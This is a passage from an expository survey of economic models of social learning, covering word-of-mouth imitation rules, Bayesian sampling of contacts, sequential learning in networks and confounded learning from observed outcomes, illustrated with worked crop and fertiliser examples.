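Popularity played this role in an earlier model by the same economists, *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1993). In that model, people see how many others use each technology and its average payoff across the whole population in the previous period. Personal luck cancels out in these averages, so the only remaining noise is the common shock. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that rational people who could see the average payoffs of a large population would always choose correctly. If the weather changes from year to year, they would need to remember several seasons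 of averages to do so.

Farmers who ignore popularity and don't remember earlier seasons will, when they reconsider, plant whichever crop did better last season. In the long run, the better crop's share of farmers averages p, the fraction of seasons in which it does better. If it does better in 80 percent of seasons, an average of 80 percent of farmers grow it. After every bad season, the fraction α of its growers who reconsider switch to the other crop.

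An example shows how the right amount of weight on popularity fixes this. Suppose the better crop's lead over the other is equally likely to take any value from −4 to +6 sacks in a given season. When farmers compare the two, they add a bonus to the more popular crop. The bonus is 5 sacks when everyone grows that crop, and it shrinks in proportion to the crop's majority, reaching zero when the population is evenly split. If almost everyone grows the better crop, farmers will switch only if the other crop yields nearly 5 sacks more, and it never yields more than 4 extra. If almost everyone grows the worse crop, the better one also needs a lead of nearly 5 sacks, which it has about one season in ten. So the population can switch from the worse crop to the better one, but it can't switch back once almost everyone grows the better one.

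The bonus works if it is between 4 and 6 sacks. With a bonus of 3, the worse crop still wins by enough every tenth season or so that farmers keep going back to it. With a bonus of 7, a better crop that starts with few growers never spreads. Nothing in the model leads farmers to choose a bonus in the right range. To work out that range, they would need to know how the crops' yields vary, which is what they are trying to learn. Even with a bonus of 5, a new and better crop takes ten seasons on average to make its first breakthrough. Ellison and Fudenberg likewise concluded that simple rules can lead to fairly efficient choices in the long run, but that adjustment can be slow when a better technology first appears.

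They also studied a population in which each technology is better for some people. It would be a mistake for everyone there to adopt the same one, and a strong preference for the popular technology could lead some people to adopt one that doesn't suit them.

### Copying in proportion to the gain

Ellison and Fudenberg took their rules as given. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, revised version published in 1998), Schlag asked which rule a forgetful person should follow. In this model, everyone chooses an option each round, sees one other person's choice and payoff, and forgets all earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the options are like.

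The 1995 rule with N = 1 means copying the other person whenever she did better. Schlag calls this "imitate if better" and shows that it fails the test. Suppose an old crop always yields 30 sacks, and a new one yields 100 sacks with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. The new crop is better on average, at 40 sacks. But when an old-crop farmer and a new-crop farmer compare harvests, the old crop does better 60 percent of the time, so farmers drop the new crop more often than they adopt it. Even if 90 percent of them grow it at the start, only 10 percent do after about twenty-two seasons, and eventually almost nobody does.

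Under "imitate if better", switching depends on how often one crop beats the other, but not by how much. Schlag's rule makes the probability of copying someone who did better proportional to the difference in yields. If yields can range from 0 to 100, the probability is the difference divided by 100. When an old-crop farmer meets a new-crop farmer, the new crop has yielded 100 in 40 percent of cases, and the old-crop farmer then switches with probability 0.7, so the overall probability of switching is 0.28. When a new-crop farmer meets an old-crop farmer, the new crop has failed in 60 percent of cases, and the new-crop farmer then switches with probability 0.3, so the overall probability is 0.18. The net flow towards the new crop is therefore 0.10, which equals the difference between the crops' average yields, 40 and 30, divided by 100.

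This works for any pair of crops because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. If the probability of switching did not change linearly with the difference, a crop with widely scattered yields could look better or worse than it is. Schlag proved that a rule passes the test only if people copy what they have seen and net switching between any two people is proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Of the several rules that meet these conditions, Schlag prefers the proportional rule because it makes people switch least often while improving their payoffs as fast as any of the others.

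One of the other rules doesn't require people to know the other person's payoff. A farmer may switch to whatever the person she meets is growing, and the larger her own harvest, the less likely she is to switch. She always switches if she harvests nothing, switches with probability 0.7 if she harvests 30, and never switches if she harvests 100. In the example, 70 percent of old-crop farmers who meet a new-crop farmer switch, and so do 60 percent of new-crop farmers who meet an old-crop one. The net flow is 0.10 again, though far more people change crops.

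If everyone in a large population uses the proportional rule and meets others at random, the number of people using each option follows a formula close to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Each option grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its payoff and the population's average payoff. According to *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024), the equation no longer holds if the probability of copying is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference, as in the widely used Fermi rule, which adds noise to people's decisions.

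The proportional rule is slow. In the example, the new crop takes about forty-four seasons to spread from 10 to 90 percent of farmers. People also have to know the lowest and highest possible payoffs. If they believed that a harvest could reach 1,000 sacks, they would switch a tenth as often, and the same change would take over four hundred seasons. If payoffs have no limits, as with the normally distributed harvests of the 1995 model, the only rules that pass the test are those under which average payoffs never change.

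Schlag shows that "imitate if better" never lowers average payoffs when both crops have the same spread of personal luck, as they do in the 1995 model. But Schlag also assumes that everyone's luck is independent, which rules out weather that affects all growers of a crop. If the weather puts the better crop ahead by 20 sacks in some seasons and behind by 20 in others, with a range of 100, proportional copying multiplies a rare crop's share by 1.2 or 0.8. These are the factors for N = 1 in the table, so the better crop is again safe only if p is above about 0.55.

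*Which one should I imitate?* extends Schlag's analysis to people who see two others. No single rule is best for them in every situation, but a modified version of proportional copying does better than the best rule for people who see only one other person. So a larger sample doesn't have to do harm. It did harm in the 1995 model because farmers gave one report on a rare crop as much weight as all their reports on the common one.

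### What depends on forgetting

Forgetful farmers keep switching because one season's luck can sway them. The other variant in the 1995 paper lets people remember past payoffs, which also makes agreement easier. Suppose, for simplicity, that every report is an average over the last two seasons. The common shocks then sometimes cancel out, and the standard deviation of personal luck falls to 0.71σ. With N = 3, the worse crop now dies out if p is above about 0.865, whereas with one season's results it survived for every p.

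Still, no fixed amount of memory is enough for every sample size, because the memory needed grows with the sample, though much more slowly. If the weather always favours the better crop, people who ask ten others need to remember at least four seasons for the worse crop to die out, and people who ask a hundred need to remember about ten.

Bala and Goyal's farmers remember everything, so one season can barely change the beliefs of a farmer with a long record, and farmers eventually stop switching crops. The two best-known results of the 1995 model, that larger samples keep both crops in use and that asking few people is best, therefore both depend on people forgetting. Farmers who remember everything generally benefit from watching an extra plot, except in cases like the Royal Family.

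Forgetting also keeps people from permanently abandoning the better crop, as Bala and Goyal's farmers sometimes do. In the 1995 model, a bad result last year doesn't count against a crop this year. In a very large population with N = 2, the better crop always recovers, however small its share has become.

Other models without individual memory get similar protection by letting people try options that nobody around them uses. In *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups* (2017), a person usually picks an option to consider with probability proportional to its popularity, and sometimes picks one at random. She then decides whether to adopt it based only on its latest result. Because of the random picks, no option disappears for good, but a few people are always trying the worse ones.

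In all these models, popularity can stand in for the records that individuals don't keep, but it is a good substitute only as long as people's choices have been following the results. If 90 percent of farmers grow a crop because it has done well for twenty seasons, a newcomer should give its popularity a lot of weight. She should give it none if they grow the crop because their parents did. A farmer who adds a fixed bonus for popularity treats both cases alike. To tell them apart, she would have to know how many growers to expect if the crop were good and how many if it were bad.

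## Asking a few people at random and reasoning from the answers

Newcomers in Banerjee and Fudenberg's model have exactly this knowledge, so they can work out how much weight popularity deserves.

Each period, newcomers replace a fraction γ of a very large population. Each newcomer asks N people, drawn at random, which crop they chose and how satisfied they are. She then applies Bayes' rule to the answers and permanently chooses a crop.

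Suppose again that 70 percent would be growing the new crop if it were good and 40 percent if it were bad. A newcomer who thinks both equally likely asks three people, and two of them grow it. Each grower multiplies her odds that the crop is good by 70/40 and the non-grower multiplies them by 30/60, so her odds rise from 1 to 1.53. If one grower had a good harvest and the other a bad one, their reports cancel out, so she is about 60 percent confident that the crop is good and plants it. Later newcomers can't see her reasoning, but they can work out how many people like her would have planted the crop if it were good and how many if it were bad, so they know how the 70 and 40 percent shares have changed.

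### Why the average payoff cannot fall

A newcomer can always copy the first person she meets. If her sample is representative, that person is a random member of the population, so copying would give her the population's average payoff. She makes the best choice she can with everything she has heard, so on average she does at least that well. The people who leave are also representative, so each period the population replaces some members with newcomers who do at least as well on average, and the average payoff can't fall. Economists call this the improvement principle.

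The average covers both states of the world, weighted by how likely each seemed at the start, so it can rise even when fewer people choose correctly in one of them. Suppose a new crop is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90 percent of people grow it if it is good and 60 percent if it is bad. Each newcomer asks one person and also gets a hint about the crop that is right 65 percent of the time. Meeting a grower multiplies her odds that the crop is good by 1.5, but an unfavourable hint divides them by 1.86, so she plants it only if she meets a grower and the hint is favourable. If the crop is good, only 58.5 percent of newcomers plant it, down from 90 percent of the people they replace. If it is bad, 79 percent of newcomers avoid it, up from 40 percent. The average share choosing correctly rises from 65 percent in the old population to almost 69 percent among newcomers.

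Banerjee and Fudenberg point out that the principle also covers people who inherit their parents' choice and must pay to change it, because keeping it already gives them the average payoff. It also covers the queue outside the restaurants, where each diner can copy the one before. The principle fails when people can't see what others chose, because they have nothing to copy.

### Why two contacts lead to agreement

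If newcomers ask at least two people, and the reports carry any information, everyone eventually makes the same choice. To prove this, Banerjee and Fudenberg first suppose that a newcomer can do no better than copy the first person she meets. The order in which she meets people carries no information, so copying the second person must be just as good. If one of them grows the new crop and the other the old, she must be indifferent between the crops whatever the two say about their harvests. But informative reports change her odds, so she can't be indifferent after every possible pair of reports. She can therefore do better than copying, and the average payoff rises.

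Average earnings keep rising as long as some newcomers meet people who disagree, but can never exceed what people would earn if everyone knew the truth. The population must therefore approach a point where everyone has made the same choice and nobody meets people who disagree.

### An example with two contacts

In this example with illustrative numbers, one of two crops is better, and people think each is equally likely to be the better one. At the start, 60 percent of people grow the better crop, whichever it is. Each newcomer asks two people, whose combined reports correctly indicate the better crop 65 percent of the time.

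If both contacts grow the same crop, the odds that it is the better one are (60/40)², or 2.25. A contrary hint lowers them only to 1.21, so she copies her contacts. If they grow different crops, their choices cancel out and she follows the hint. The share of newcomers who choose correctly is therefore

0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.672

More generally, if a share x of the population grows the better crop, a share x² + 1.3x(1 − x) of newcomers choose it. This exceeds x by 0.3x(1 − x), so each period the share grows by

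γ × 0.3 × x(1 − x)

This gives a logistic curve, on which growth is fastest when the population is evenly split and slows as one crop takes over. The logarithm of the ratio x/(1 − x) rises by about 0.3γ each period. To get from 60 to 99 percent, the ratio must rise from 1.5 to 99, which takes about 14/γ periods, or about 140 years if a tenth of the farmers leave each year.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of people each newcomer asks.

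| People asked | How newcomers choose | What happens to the share growing the better crop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They follow the hint | It rises towards 65 percent and stays there |
| 2 | They copy their contacts if these agree, and otherwise follow the hint | It reaches 99 percent after about 14/γ periods |
| 3 | They soon begin to follow the majority, whatever the hint | It reaches 99 percent after about 6/γ periods |

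Once more than 65 percent grow the better crop, newcomers with three contacts ignore their hints. This fits another of Banerjee and Fudenberg's results, that everyone comes to agree when newcomers ask three or more people, even if the reports are worthless. When 60 percent grow the better crop, at least two of three contacts grow it 64.8 percent of the time, so following the majority raises the share.

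Following the majority works only if newcomers know that most people start on the better crop. If only 40 percent started on it, the majority of three would be right 35.2 percent of the time, and the better crop would die out. Banerjee and Fudenberg's newcomers would know in that case that the less popular crop was the better one, and would choose it. People with two contacts don't need this knowledge. If they copy their contacts when the two agree and otherwise go by the reports, the better crop's share rises from any starting point, because 0.3x(1 − x) is always positive. From 10 percent, it reaches 99 percent after about 23/γ periods.

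When their contacts disagree, newcomers with larger samples can't go by the reports alone. Ellison and Fudenberg's forgetful farmers do this, and it can keep the worse crop in use forever. Banerjee and Fudenberg calculate that this rule leads everyone to the better crop only if that crop looks better in more than (N − 1)/N of mixed samples, where N is the number of contacts. That is two thirds for three contacts and 90 percent for ten. A newcomer who applies Bayes' rule would treat one grower against two as weak support for a crop, and wouldn't be swayed by an ordinary good report about it.

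### The trap of asking one person

A newcomer with one contact never hears from two people who disagree. In the example, the hint is at first stronger evidence than her contact's choice, so she follows it and is right 65 percent of the time. As the share approaches 65 percent, the contact's choice becomes as good a guide as the hint. Above 65 percent it is a better guide, so everybody copies and the share stops changing, as in the village that stayed at 95 percent.

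Each newcomer with one contact is right to copy, but her choice then doesn't reflect her own hint, so later newcomers learn no more from it than from her contact's choice. With two contacts, most newcomers also copy once most people agree, but those whose contacts disagree still use their own hints, and their choices add new information to the population.

Banerjee and Fudenberg find that when each person asks one contact and reports have limited strength, such resting points form a whole region, and the population stops at the first one it reaches. Everyone ends up using the better option only if everyone started with it.

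### How everyone can agree on the wrong option

Everyone may end up agreeing on the worse crop. Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that everyone will agree on the better one if newcomers ask at least two people, the reports can be strong enough to overturn people's initial beliefs, and each state of the world leads to one particular initial share. We can see why by going through the four ways everyone could agree.

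- Everyone grows the better crop in both states. No newcomer has a reason to do otherwise.
- Everyone grows the worse crop in both states. A newcomer who meets only growers of the new crop can infer that the old one is better, so she switches.
- Everyone grows the old crop in both states. Its popularity is then no evidence, and a newcomer who initially favours the new crop plants it.
- Everyone grows the new crop in both states. Its popularity is again no evidence, so a newcomer relies on her initial belief and the reports. If the reports can be bad enough, some newcomers switch to the old crop.

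The last case depends on how many people she asks. Suppose newcomers start out 60 percent confident that the new crop is good and hear only of successes and failures. With two contacts, even two failures leave the odds that it is good just above one, so everyone keeps growing the new crop even if it is bad. With three contacts, three failures lower the odds to 0.82, and newcomers who hear of them plant the old crop. This happens to 17 percent of newcomers if the new crop is bad and 9 percent if it is good. The new crop is therefore more popular when it is good, so its popularity becomes evidence of its quality, and the population moves to the better crop.

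The third condition fails when early adoption depends on something besides quality. Banerjee and Fudenberg suggest that an unknown fraction of early adopters may simply like novelty, or may have chosen an option because of a large introductory discount. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance, whatever the crop's quality, that the merchant gave away seed. Everyone now grows the new crop if it is good, and also if it is bad and the seed was free. If people were initially 60 percent confident that the new crop was good, it is good and popular with probability 0.6, and bad and popular with probability 0.2. Its popularity gives odds of three to one that it is good. Hearing of three failures lowers these odds only to 1.64, so nobody switches, and the population grows the wrong crop in one case out of five. If newcomers asked six people, hearing of six failures would lower the odds to 0.9, and the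 agreement would break down.

The more convincing the reports can be, the less likely a lasting mistake is. Let r be the largest factor by which reports can change a newcomer's odds. Agreement lasts only if the odds in favour of the popular crop are at least r, since otherwise the worst reports would persuade somebody to choose the other crop. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and people hear as much about one crop as about the other, the probability that everyone is wrong is at most 1/(1 + r). With single successes and failures at our 55 and 45 percent, this limit is 35 percent for three contacts, where r is 1.83, and 12 percent for ten. If people report normally distributed yields, r has no upper limit, and everyone ends up with the better crop.

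Agreement on the wrong crop is also fragile. If an accident moves a few people onto the better crop and the average payoff rises slightly, the population can never return to where it was, because the average can't fall. Other small disturbances can leave a mistaken agreement in place, so Banerjee and Fudenberg class these points as neither stable nor unstable. Agreement on the better crop in both states is stable in the ordinary sense, because the population comes back to it after any small disturbance.

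### Unrepresentative samples

People rarely hear from a representative sample. Banerjee and Fudenberg assume that newcomers know how their samples are biased and allow for it. The bias still affects what they can learn, and copying the first person they meet may no longer give them the average payoff.

In an extreme case, a newspaper always interviews one grower of each crop. Its readers learn nothing about which crop is more popular, so each generation can rely only on the growers' reports. If these reports point to the better crop 65 percent of the time, the share of newcomers who choose it stays at 65 percent in every generation.

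People may also notice unusual choices more than common ones. Banerjee and Fudenberg's example is one person dressed in black in a crowd of a thousand dressed in white. Suppose 1 percent of people still grow the worse crop, but they stand out so much that each contact has a 20 percent chance of being one of them. Then 4 percent of newcomers with two contacts meet two growers of the worse crop. These newcomers know that unusual choices stand out, but meeting two growers is still much more likely if the crop is popular, so they adopt it. The worse crop's share then rises above 1 percent, so the population can't settle on the better crop.

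In the example with two contacts, a smaller bias is enough for the worse crop to survive. When that crop is rare, nearly all the newcomers who adopt it have met one of its growers and got a misleading hint. The share of newcomers who adopt it is about 0.7 times the chance that a given contact grows it. The worse crop therefore survives if people meet its growers more than about 1.4 times as often as they would by meeting people at random.

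Overlooking rare choices has the opposite effect when nearly everyone uses the better option, since newcomers seldom meet the few people who don't. But this bias towards the popular choice can also stop a population from reaching that point, because most people may go on using one option whether or not it is the better one. With very large samples neither bias matters much, because newcomers can ignore popularity and learn nearly everything from the reports.

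If satisfied people talk more, newcomers hear more often from users of the better option, because that option satisfies more people. By copying the first person they meet, they then get more than the average payoff, so the average rises until everyone has chosen correctly. Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that this happens from any starting point, with any number of states and even if the reports are weak. This bias also frees newcomers with one contact from the trap. Suppose satisfied farmers are twice as likely to talk, and the crops succeed 55 and 45 percent of the time. If newcomers copied whoever spoke to them, the better crop's share would go from 60 to 99 percent in about 64/γ periods. The rise is slow but doesn't stall.

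If dissatisfied people talk more, newcomers hear too often from users of the worse option. Banerjee and Fudenberg quote a marketing book's claim that customers tell three people about a good experience and ten about a bad one. At the same success rates, newcomers would then hear from growers of the worse crop 11 percent more often than from growers of the better one. If each newcomer heard from only one grower, the population could not settle on the better crop, because the few remaining growers of the worse one would attract more than their share of newcomers. In the example with two contacts, the bias would have to be much larger for the worse crop to survive.

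If so few people talk that some newcomers hear from nobody, those newcomers choose whatever looked better at the start. This pushes the population towards that option, whether or not it is the right one.

### People who choose one at a time

In a very large population, luck averages out every period, but if people choose one at a time, a few early mistakes can affect everyone who follows. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) studies people who choose in turn. Each person gets a private hint and sees what some earlier people chose, but not how they fared. She knows whom she is observing and applies Bayes' rule.

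Their main result is that the probability of choosing correctly approaches one, even if each person sees a single random predecessor, as long as two conditions hold. Hints must occasionally be arbitrarily strong, and for any fixed group of early people, the chance that a newcomer sees nobody outside that group must shrink to zero as the line grows. The proof uses a stronger improvement principle. A person can copy the one she sees unless her own hint is strong enough to show that he is probably wrong, so she is more likely to choose correctly than he was. The improvement shrinks to zero only as his chance of being right approaches one.

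The second condition fails, for example, if the person in place n sees each of her n − 1 predecessors independently with probability 3/(n − 1). She sees three people on average, but however long the line gets, about 5 percent of newcomers see nobody. They have only their own hints, and some of them will always be wrong. If the probability were 3/√(n − 1) instead, the average number of contacts would keep growing and the line would learn.

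Acemoglu and colleagues find that the line doesn't learn completely from random samples of any fixed size if there is a limit to how strong a hint can be. Banerjee and Fudenberg find that two contacts are enough. The results differ because a line can have bad luck at the start. If late arrivals were almost always right, someone whose contacts all agreed would copy them whatever her hint. But there is some chance that the first thousand people all choose the wrong option. Nearly everyone after them would then see only that option and copy it, so late arrivals can't almost always be right. Such a bad start can't happen in a very large population with the same kind of hints, because it is certain that about 65 percent of those who choose by hint alone will choose correctly.

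Banerjee and Fudenberg suspected that the two settings could be combined. They imagined many queues side by side, where each person sees two choices picked at random from the previous round across all the queues. Some people would see one choice of each kind and use their own hints. Banerjee and Fudenberg conjectured that, with enough queues, most people would eventually choose correctly.

A line can also learn from limited hints if a few people choose without seeing much. Suppose the person in place n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees everyone before her. Only about fourteen of the first million people then choose independently. Their number grows without limit, but the chance that any given newcomer is one of them shrinks to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a line learns completely. It would not if the independent people had fixed places, such as the prime-numbered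 ones, because people in those places would keep making mistakes at the same rate for ever.

Celebrities also do less harm when people know whom they are observing. If everyone sees the first person in the line and one random predecessor, people can allow for the first person appearing in every sample, and learning still succeeds if hints can be arbitrarily strong. In the related model of Smith and Sorensen's *Rational Social Learning by Random Sampling* (2013), people see a random sample without knowing who is in it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, learning in that model fails whenever somebody appears in later samples too often.

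Complete learning may still take too long to be useful. *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks*, by Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, compares people who see the latest choice with people who see a random earlier one. In its example, the first person is wrong a quarter of the time, and someone who observes a person with error probability e is wrong with probability e − e². If everyone watches the person just before her, the error falls to 1 percent within about a hundred people. If everyone watches a random predecessor, it takes about 150 people to reach 10 percent and around 10^41 to reach 1 percent. Random sampling is slower because people keep observing early choosers, who chose when little was known. In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, these early choosers gradually leave the population, so newcomers stop meeting them.

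### When the better option changes

So far, the better crop has always stayed better. Pests, prices and rival technologies can change which crop is better, and the rules that help a population agree then make it slow to respond. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) studies a model in which the better of two options switches with a small probability each period. New people arrive every period, see some of the previous period's choices, and can get a private hint, sometimes at a cost.

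In the example with two contacts, suppose everyone leaves after one period. Newcomers copy their contacts if the two agree and otherwise follow a hint that is right 65 percent of the time. A rare crop's share is then multiplied by 1.3 in each period when it is the better crop and by 0.7 in each period when it is the worse one. After twenty periods as the worse crop, its share is about 1,250 times smaller, and it needs twenty-seven periods as the better crop to recover. If each crop is better half of the time, one good and one bad period leave a rare crop with 91 percent of its former share. It therefore dwindles away, and everyone ends up growing the other crop for ever, even when that crop is the worse one.

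But if everyone always grows a crop, its popularity is no evidence of its quality, so a sensible newcomer would not copy. Lévy and colleagues conclude that in equilibrium, where everyone responds correctly to what others do, people with two contacts can never gain by ignoring their own hints. If all hints are equally strong and free, they choose correctly 65 percent of the time, no better than someone who asked nobody. This holds however rarely the better crop changes, as long as it sometimes does. If it never changed, two contacts would be enough for everyone to choose correctly, and Lévy and colleagues show this is true even when hints are costly.

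People who ask one contact earn more than people who ask two when hints cost something and vary in strength, and changes are rare.

Larger samples help only to a limited extent. When changes are rare, nearly everyone makes the same choice at any given time. After a change, most newcomers still meet only people who use the old option, so they copy it and the new one spreads very slowly. Once enough people use the new option that many newcomers meet one of them, newcomers rely on their hints and the population switches quickly. Lévy and colleagues prove that if hints are accurate and cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which people with larger samples again do only as well as if they had asked nobody. Their proof requires hints that are right more than about 87 percent of the time when people ask three others, and about 99 percent when they ask ten. With three contacts and weaker hints,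 they calculate that people can do better than by hints alone but cannot always choose correctly.

Accurate hints can do harm, because people who get them tend to choose alike. Newcomers then see less disagreement and rely less on their own hints. When hints are accurate, a population is also slow to start leaving an outdated option but then moves quickly to the right one, so a small minority is more likely to be growing than shrinking. A newcomer who meets two growers of one crop and one of another may therefore do best to plant the crop that only one of them grows.

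This problem has two possible solutions. If hints are free and can be arbitrarily strong, the popular option is almost always the right one when changes are rare, because even people whose contacts all agree sometimes receive a hint strong enough to make them switch. Otherwise, a planner could tell a small fraction of the people whose contacts all agree to follow their hints anyway. After a change, the newly right option would then start from a small but useful share, and the population would spend very little time on the wrong one. Newcomers who choose for themselves follow their hints too seldom, because the benefit goes mainly to later newcomers.

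## Seeing results without seeing choices

In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, the average payoff never falls because newcomers can always copy someone. People who see only others' results can't do this. A farmer may notice that her neighbour had a good harvest without knowing how much fertiliser he used. *Learning from Others' Outcomes* (Wolitzky 2018) studies newcomers who see results but not choices. If an innovation can produce better results than the old method, nearly everyone ends up choosing correctly when samples are large. If it saves money but produces slightly worse results, many people go on choosing wrongly, however many results each newcomer sees.

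Wolitzky thinks that people often see others' results without seeing their choices when the choice is an input into production. Parents can more easily see which children fall ill than which ones took preventive medicine. A firm can see how often a competitor runs out of stock without knowing how the competitor manages its deliveries. Restaurants are the opposite case, because passers-by can see the queue but not whether the diners enjoy their meals.

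### How a good harvest can be bad news

As in Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, newcomers replace a fraction γ of the population each period and choose only once. The safe option succeeds with probability χ and the new one with probability π, which is higher in the good state than in the bad one. The new option may cost more or less than the safe one, and it is worth using only in the good state. Before choosing, a newcomer learns whether each of K people, drawn at random, succeeded or failed. If a share x of the population uses the new option, the chance that any one of these people succeeded is

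σ = xπ + (1 − x)χ

As before, newcomers know what x would be in each state.

Wolitzky's main example is fertiliser. A full dose gives a successful harvest 90 percent of the time, whether the state is good or bad. Half a dose does so 80 percent of the time in the good state and 70 percent in the bad one. Suppose that farmers initially think the two states equally likely, and that halving the dose saves 0.16 of the value of a successful harvest. Including this saving, half a dose is worth 0.96 in the good state and 0.86 in the bad one, while a full dose is worth 0.90 in both. Half a dose is worth 0.91 on average, so a farmer with no other information uses it. She prefers the full dose only if her confidence in the good state falls below 40 percent.

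The table shows how one harvest changes her odds on the good state, depending on how many farmers use half a dose in each state.

| Share using half a dose, good state | Share using half a dose, bad state | Success rate, good state | Success rate, bad state | Effect of a success on her odds | Effect of a failure on her odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% | × 1.14 | × 0.67 |
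| 100% | 50% | 80% | 80% | none | none |
| 100% | 10% | 80% | 88% | × 0.91 | × 1.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 90% | × 0.89 | × 2 |

If everyone uses half a dose in both states, a failed harvest is evidence that half a dose works badly. But if farmers use it only when it pays, a failed harvest is evidence that they are using it, and therefore that it pays. A farmer who knew how much fertiliser went on the plot would not have this problem, because a failure with half a dose always lowers the odds she puts on it paying by a third.

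Wolitzky calls the shares aligned when success is more common in the good state, so that a success is good news about the innovation, and misaligned when a success is bad news.

Half a dose is a cost-saving innovation because it costs less than the old method but succeeds less often, even in the good state. Other examples are a seed that needs less labour and skipping a vaccine. An outcome-improving innovation, such as a maize variety that costs more but may yield better, succeeds more often than the old method in the good state. If everyone used an outcome-improving innovation exactly when it was worth using, successes would be more common in the good state, so the shares would be aligned. If everyone did the same with a cost-saving innovation, failures would be more common in the good state, so the shares would be misaligned.

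### The line that a population cannot cross

We can plot the two shares on a square. Let x₁, on the vertical axis, be the share using half a dose in the good state, and let x₀, on the horizontal axis, be the share using it in the bad state. The ideal is the top left corner, where everyone uses half a dose in the good state and nobody does in the bad state.

The success rate is 0.9 − 0.1x₁ in the good state and 0.9 − 0.2x₀ in the bad state. The two are equal when

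x₁ = 2x₀

that is, when half a dose is twice as common in the good state as in the bad one. The points where this is true form a line from the bottom left corner to the middle of the top edge. To the right of the line a successful harvest is good news about half a dose, and to the left it is bad news.

If the first farmers know nothing beyond their initial beliefs, they all use half a dose in both states, so the population starts in the top right corner. It would have to cross the line to reach the ideal, but Wolitzky's first theorem shows that it can't. On the line, newcomers learn nothing from harvests, so they all follow their initial beliefs and use half a dose. This moves the population back towards the top right corner.

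Pei gives a short proof that works for any success rates. When all newcomers choose the new option, the share using it grows at the rate γ(1 − x) in each state. The success rate in the good state minus the success rate in the bad state, which is zero on the line, then grows at the rate

γ(π₁ − π₀)

where π₁ and π₀ are the new option's success rates in the two states. This is always positive, so the population can only move to the side where success is good news. If a tenth of the farmers leave each year, the gap opens at one percentage point a year.

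The theorem applies to outcome-improving innovations too, but for them the line doesn't keep the population from reaching the ideal. Suppose an old seed succeeds 50 percent of the time, and a new seed costs more but succeeds 80 percent of the time in the good state and 60 percent in the bad state. The success rates in the two states are equal when x₁ is a third of x₀, which defines the line. The population starts at the top right corner and the ideal is the top left corner, both on the side of the line where a success is evidence of the good state. A population that somehow started on the other side would cross the line on its way to the ideal, because newcomers who learn nothing move it in the right direction.

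Wolitzky's second theorem covers the case where newcomers see many results. Away from the line, a large enough sample reveals the state, so newcomers choose correctly and the population moves towards the ideal. With an outcome-improving innovation, the population gets as close to the ideal as one likes if K is large enough and enough time passes. With a cost-saving innovation and a poorly informed first generation, it moves towards the ideal until it nears the line, then stays near the line forever.

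The sample may need to be very large. Suppose the new crop succeeds either 55 or 45 percent of the time, the old one succeeds 50 percent of the time, and newcomers start out 60 percent confident that the new one is better. If each newcomer sees a hundred harvests without knowing which crop produced them, about 82 percent of farmers eventually grow the new crop if it is better, and about 39 percent do if it is worse. With a thousand harvests each, those shares are 96 and 7 percent. If newcomers can also see which crop each contact grew, a sample of two can be enough.

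### What the fertiliser users lose

Ideally, farmers would earn 0.96 in the good state and 0.90 in the bad one, an average of 0.93. If everyone used half a dose in both states, the average would be 0.91. The best point that an initially uninformed population can reach or approach is the middle of the top edge. There everyone uses half a dose in the good state, but half the farmers also use it in the bad state, where it doesn't pay. The average payoff is then 0.92, so at least half of an uninformed population's loss remains.

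Wolitzky shows that for any cost-saving innovation the fraction of the loss that must remain is

(χ − π₁)/(χ − π₀)

In the example this fraction is 0.1/0.2, or one half. If half a dose succeeded 85 percent of the time in the good state, it would be a quarter. Social learning can therefore do more good when the innovation works nearly as well as the old method in the good state and much worse in the bad one.

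The population does not settle at the best point. The table shows where it ends up in the fertiliser example when everyone in the first generation uses half a dose.

| Harvests each newcomer sees | Share using half a dose when it pays | Share using half a dose when it doesn't | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.910 |
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 0.910 |
| 10 | 90% | 77% | 0.912 |
| 100 | 85% | 59% | 0.914 |
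| More and more, without limit | 82% | 41% | 0.916 |
| Best point on the line | 100% | 50% | 0.920 |
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 0.930 |

With very large samples, newcomers at first learn the state easily. In the bad state they all choose the full dose, and if a tenth of farmers leave each year, the share using half a dose takes about seven years to fall to 50 percent. By then the average payoff has risen to 0.92, but the harvests are almost uninformative, so newcomers start making mistakes in both states. The share using half a dose then falls along the line to 82 percent in the good state and 41 percent in the bad state, and the average payoff falls to 0.916. The improvement principle would rule out such a fall if newcomers could see choices.

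Even a farmer who sees ten thousand harvests can't work out which state she is in, because by that time the success rates in the two states differ by less than half a percentage point. If the difference were larger, newcomers would recognise the state more easily, and more of them would choose correctly. The shares would then move closer to the line, which would make the difference smaller again.

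Economists call this confounded learning. Observations become equally likely in every state, so observers learn nothing from seeing more of them. Here, observers can't separate how well the new method works from how many people use it. A success rate of 80 percent could mean that everyone uses half a dose and the method is worth using, or that half the farmers use it and it isn't.

In earlier models of confounded learning, such as those of McLennan and of Smith and Sørensen, people see one another's choices, and chance may lead a population to a point where observations stop being informative. Wolitzky's population is so large that chance does not affect its path. With any finite sample, it also never settles exactly at such a point, because newcomers there would learn nothing, so they would all adopt the innovation and move the population away.

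### Small samples

When each newcomer sees only one result, outcome-improving innovations also lead to lasting mistakes. The kind of mistake depends on whether the old method can produce the same good result as the new one.

Suppose a good result is a large maize harvest. The old seed gives one half the time. A new variety almost always gives one on suitable soil but does so only 20 percent of the time on unsuitable soil. Newcomers plant the new variety if the one harvest they see is large. On suitable soil nearly everyone ends up planting it. On unsuitable soil, the share who plant it settles where it equals the success rate:

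x₀ = 0.2x₀ + 0.5(1 − x₀)

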